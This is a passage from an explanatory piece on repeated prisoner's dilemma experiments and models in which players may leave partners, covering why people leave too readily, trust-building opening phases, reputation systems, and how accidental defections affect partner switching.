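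The people who left were mostly right about their partner's effort. In the three treatments where the solo project could succeed, 158 of the 178 departures were by people who expected enough effort from their partner to make staying worthwhile, provided that the partner stayed. But when they left, they underestimated the chance that their partner would stay by 20 to 29 percentage points. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people left because they were too afraid of being left alone. People in Pittsburgh were similarly pessimistic when the leaver got more, although their fear was justified.

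Failures also led people to leave, especially when solo work paid badly. But a failure is weak evidence that the partner shirked. The project fails 33 per cent of the time if both partners make an effort of 5, and 52 per cent of the time if one of them makes no effort. A failure therefore raises the odds of shirking by a factor of only 1.6, compared with 25 in Pittsburgh, so players had much more reason to give the benefit of the doubt. Players could also return after leaving, but they seldom re-established a joint project, and their partners did not work harder when they did.

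### Leaving to find somebody else

In *Flexibility and Reputation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Dorothée Honhon and Kyle Hyndman varied whether players could leave a partner for a new one. Players saw exactly what their partner had done, so there were no accidents to excuse. Cooperation was highest when pairs had to stay together, lower when either partner could end the relationship, and lowest when players got a random partner every round.

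Many players seem to have left too readily. When players had no information about reputations, pairs that stayed together after one of them defected went on to achieve 43 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 13 per cent for those that separated. The gap probably overstates the benefit of forgiving, because pairs that stay together may be more cooperative to begin with. But people who leave also enter a pool containing many others whose partnerships have failed.

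The researchers also tried requiring both partners to agree to a separation. Cooperation was 49 per cent under this rule and 39 per cent when either partner could leave alone, but with three sessions of each, the difference was not significant. Asking to leave seems to have hurt the relationship. After at least one defection, people cooperated 31 per cent of the time if nobody had asked to separate, but 14 per cent if one partner had asked and the other had refused.

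Information about reputation changed the value of leaving. When players could see scores based on past actions, those who separated after one defection did about as well as those who stayed. These scores and ratings given by partners both raised cooperation when players could change partners, but only ratings raised it when pairs had to stay together. Honhon and Hyndman argue that reputation systems work better if they forgive early defections, because people can then learn the value of cooperation before a bad record traps them.

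In *Flexibility in Long-Term Relationships*, Hyndman and Honhon (2020) compared binding agreements with ones that partners could end, in a setting where outcomes were noisy. According to Wilson and Wu, who cite an earlier version, people slightly preferred the flexible agreements but ended them too often because they overreacted to recent bad outcomes.

The option to leave raised cooperation in Pittsburgh, left the quality of joint projects unchanged in Jena, and was associated with less cooperation in Honhon and Hyndman's experiment. In all three experiments, however, people often left when they would probably have earned more by staying. The difference in cooperation may be partly due to what happened to defectors after a break-up. In Pittsburgh, a defector whose partner left could not exploit anybody else in that game, whereas in Honhon and Hyndman's experiment a defector could start again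 with a new partner.

*Mutual choice of partner and communication in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2018) reports that cooperation rose strongly when people formed partnerships by mutual consent.

### Why trust has to start slowly

*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2009) models a large population of players who meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. After each round, either player can end the partnership and find a new partner, who knows nothing about the player's past. Players see each other's actions without error.

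Tit-for-tat and Grim fail in this setting because a defector can leave before the partner retaliates. If everybody cooperated with new partners, a player could defect on each one, leave immediately, and earn 8 points in every round while the others earned 6. So there is no equilibrium in which everybody cooperates from the first round.

One solution is for new partners to defect for a while before they cooperate, and to leave anyone who defects after that. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara call this opening phase trust-building. It works because a player who cheats and leaves has to go through the unprofitable phase again with each new partner.

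Suppose that chance breaks up one pair in eight after each round, and that there are no errors. If the opening lasts T rounds, cheating and running does not pay when

(b − c) × (1 − (7/8)^(T + 1)) ≥ b × 1/8

When a player loses 2 points by cooperating and the partner gains 8, one opening round is enough. If the partner gains only 3, players need three opening rounds. A single opening round reduces each player's average from 6 points a round to 5.25, because one pair in eight is new at any time.

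The average payoff can be higher when only some players start with a defection than when everybody does. In such a mixed population, some players cooperate at once, while others defect in round one and cooperate from round two. Two players of the same kind stay together, but a mismatched pair separates. Anyone who cheats and leaves therefore risks meeting a player of the other kind, which discourages cheating without requiring everybody to start with a defection. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara give a stable example with this higher payoff, in which about 88 per cent of players cooperate at once.

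*Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* extends the model by letting partners who have reached the cooperative phase write each other a letter. A new partner cannot check the letter's contents, but the letter's existence alone shortens the opening phase.

### Does the option to leave help cooperation evolve?

An easy exit can help cooperation despite the need for an opening phase. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) ran simulations of 100 players whose strategies could mutate and spread, varying the benefit-to-cost ratio from 1 to 6 and the continuation probability from 0.01 to 0.95. The option to leave never lowered cooperation, and raised its average by 42 per cent. That figure depends on the range of ratios they chose.

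Part of the explanation is that cooperators who leave defectors end up with one another, while defectors keep returning to the pool of single players, where they mostly meet other defectors. If defectors are rare, though, retaliation contains them better than leaving does, because a player who stays and defects forever limits the defector to the payoff from mutual defection, whereas leaving frees the defector to exploit someone else.

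Graser and colleagues compared these two kinds of punishment in a population where both competed with players who always defected. Leaving did better unless defectors were so common that a new partner would probably be one too. In that case, cooperation was already dying out under both kinds of punishment.

The option to leave also makes it easier for a population to escape from general defection. When everybody defects, leaving doesn't lower a player's payoff, so players who defect and then leave can become common by chance. A player who defects once, stays, and cooperates with anyone else who stays can then spread. Without the option to leave, players willing to answer cooperation with cooperation have to become common first, and somebody then has to risk cooperating with them.

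### Adding accidents

Graser and colleagues assume, like the 2009 model, that players never make mistakes. They cite a result that vanishingly rare errors have a vanishingly small effect on which strategies evolve, but that result doesn't cover an error rate as high as 1/8.

Suppose that in the game with b = 8 and c = 2, each new pair intends to defect in round one and cooperate afterwards. A pair separates after any later defection, and chance also breaks up one pair in eight after each round. Each player then averages about 4.0 points a round with errors and 5.25 without. Two Grim players who can't change partners average about 2.5, and two generous tit-for-tat players average 5.0. Finding a new partner is therefore much better than endless retaliation but worse than forgiving the old one.

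A player who always intends to defect averages 3.7 points in this population, so the threat of leaving still deters cheating. But a cooperative pair now lasts only about three rounds after the opening, and an accident ends most of these pairs before chance would have separated them. Both players lose about 3.7 points in each accidental break-up, because they must start again with someone new.
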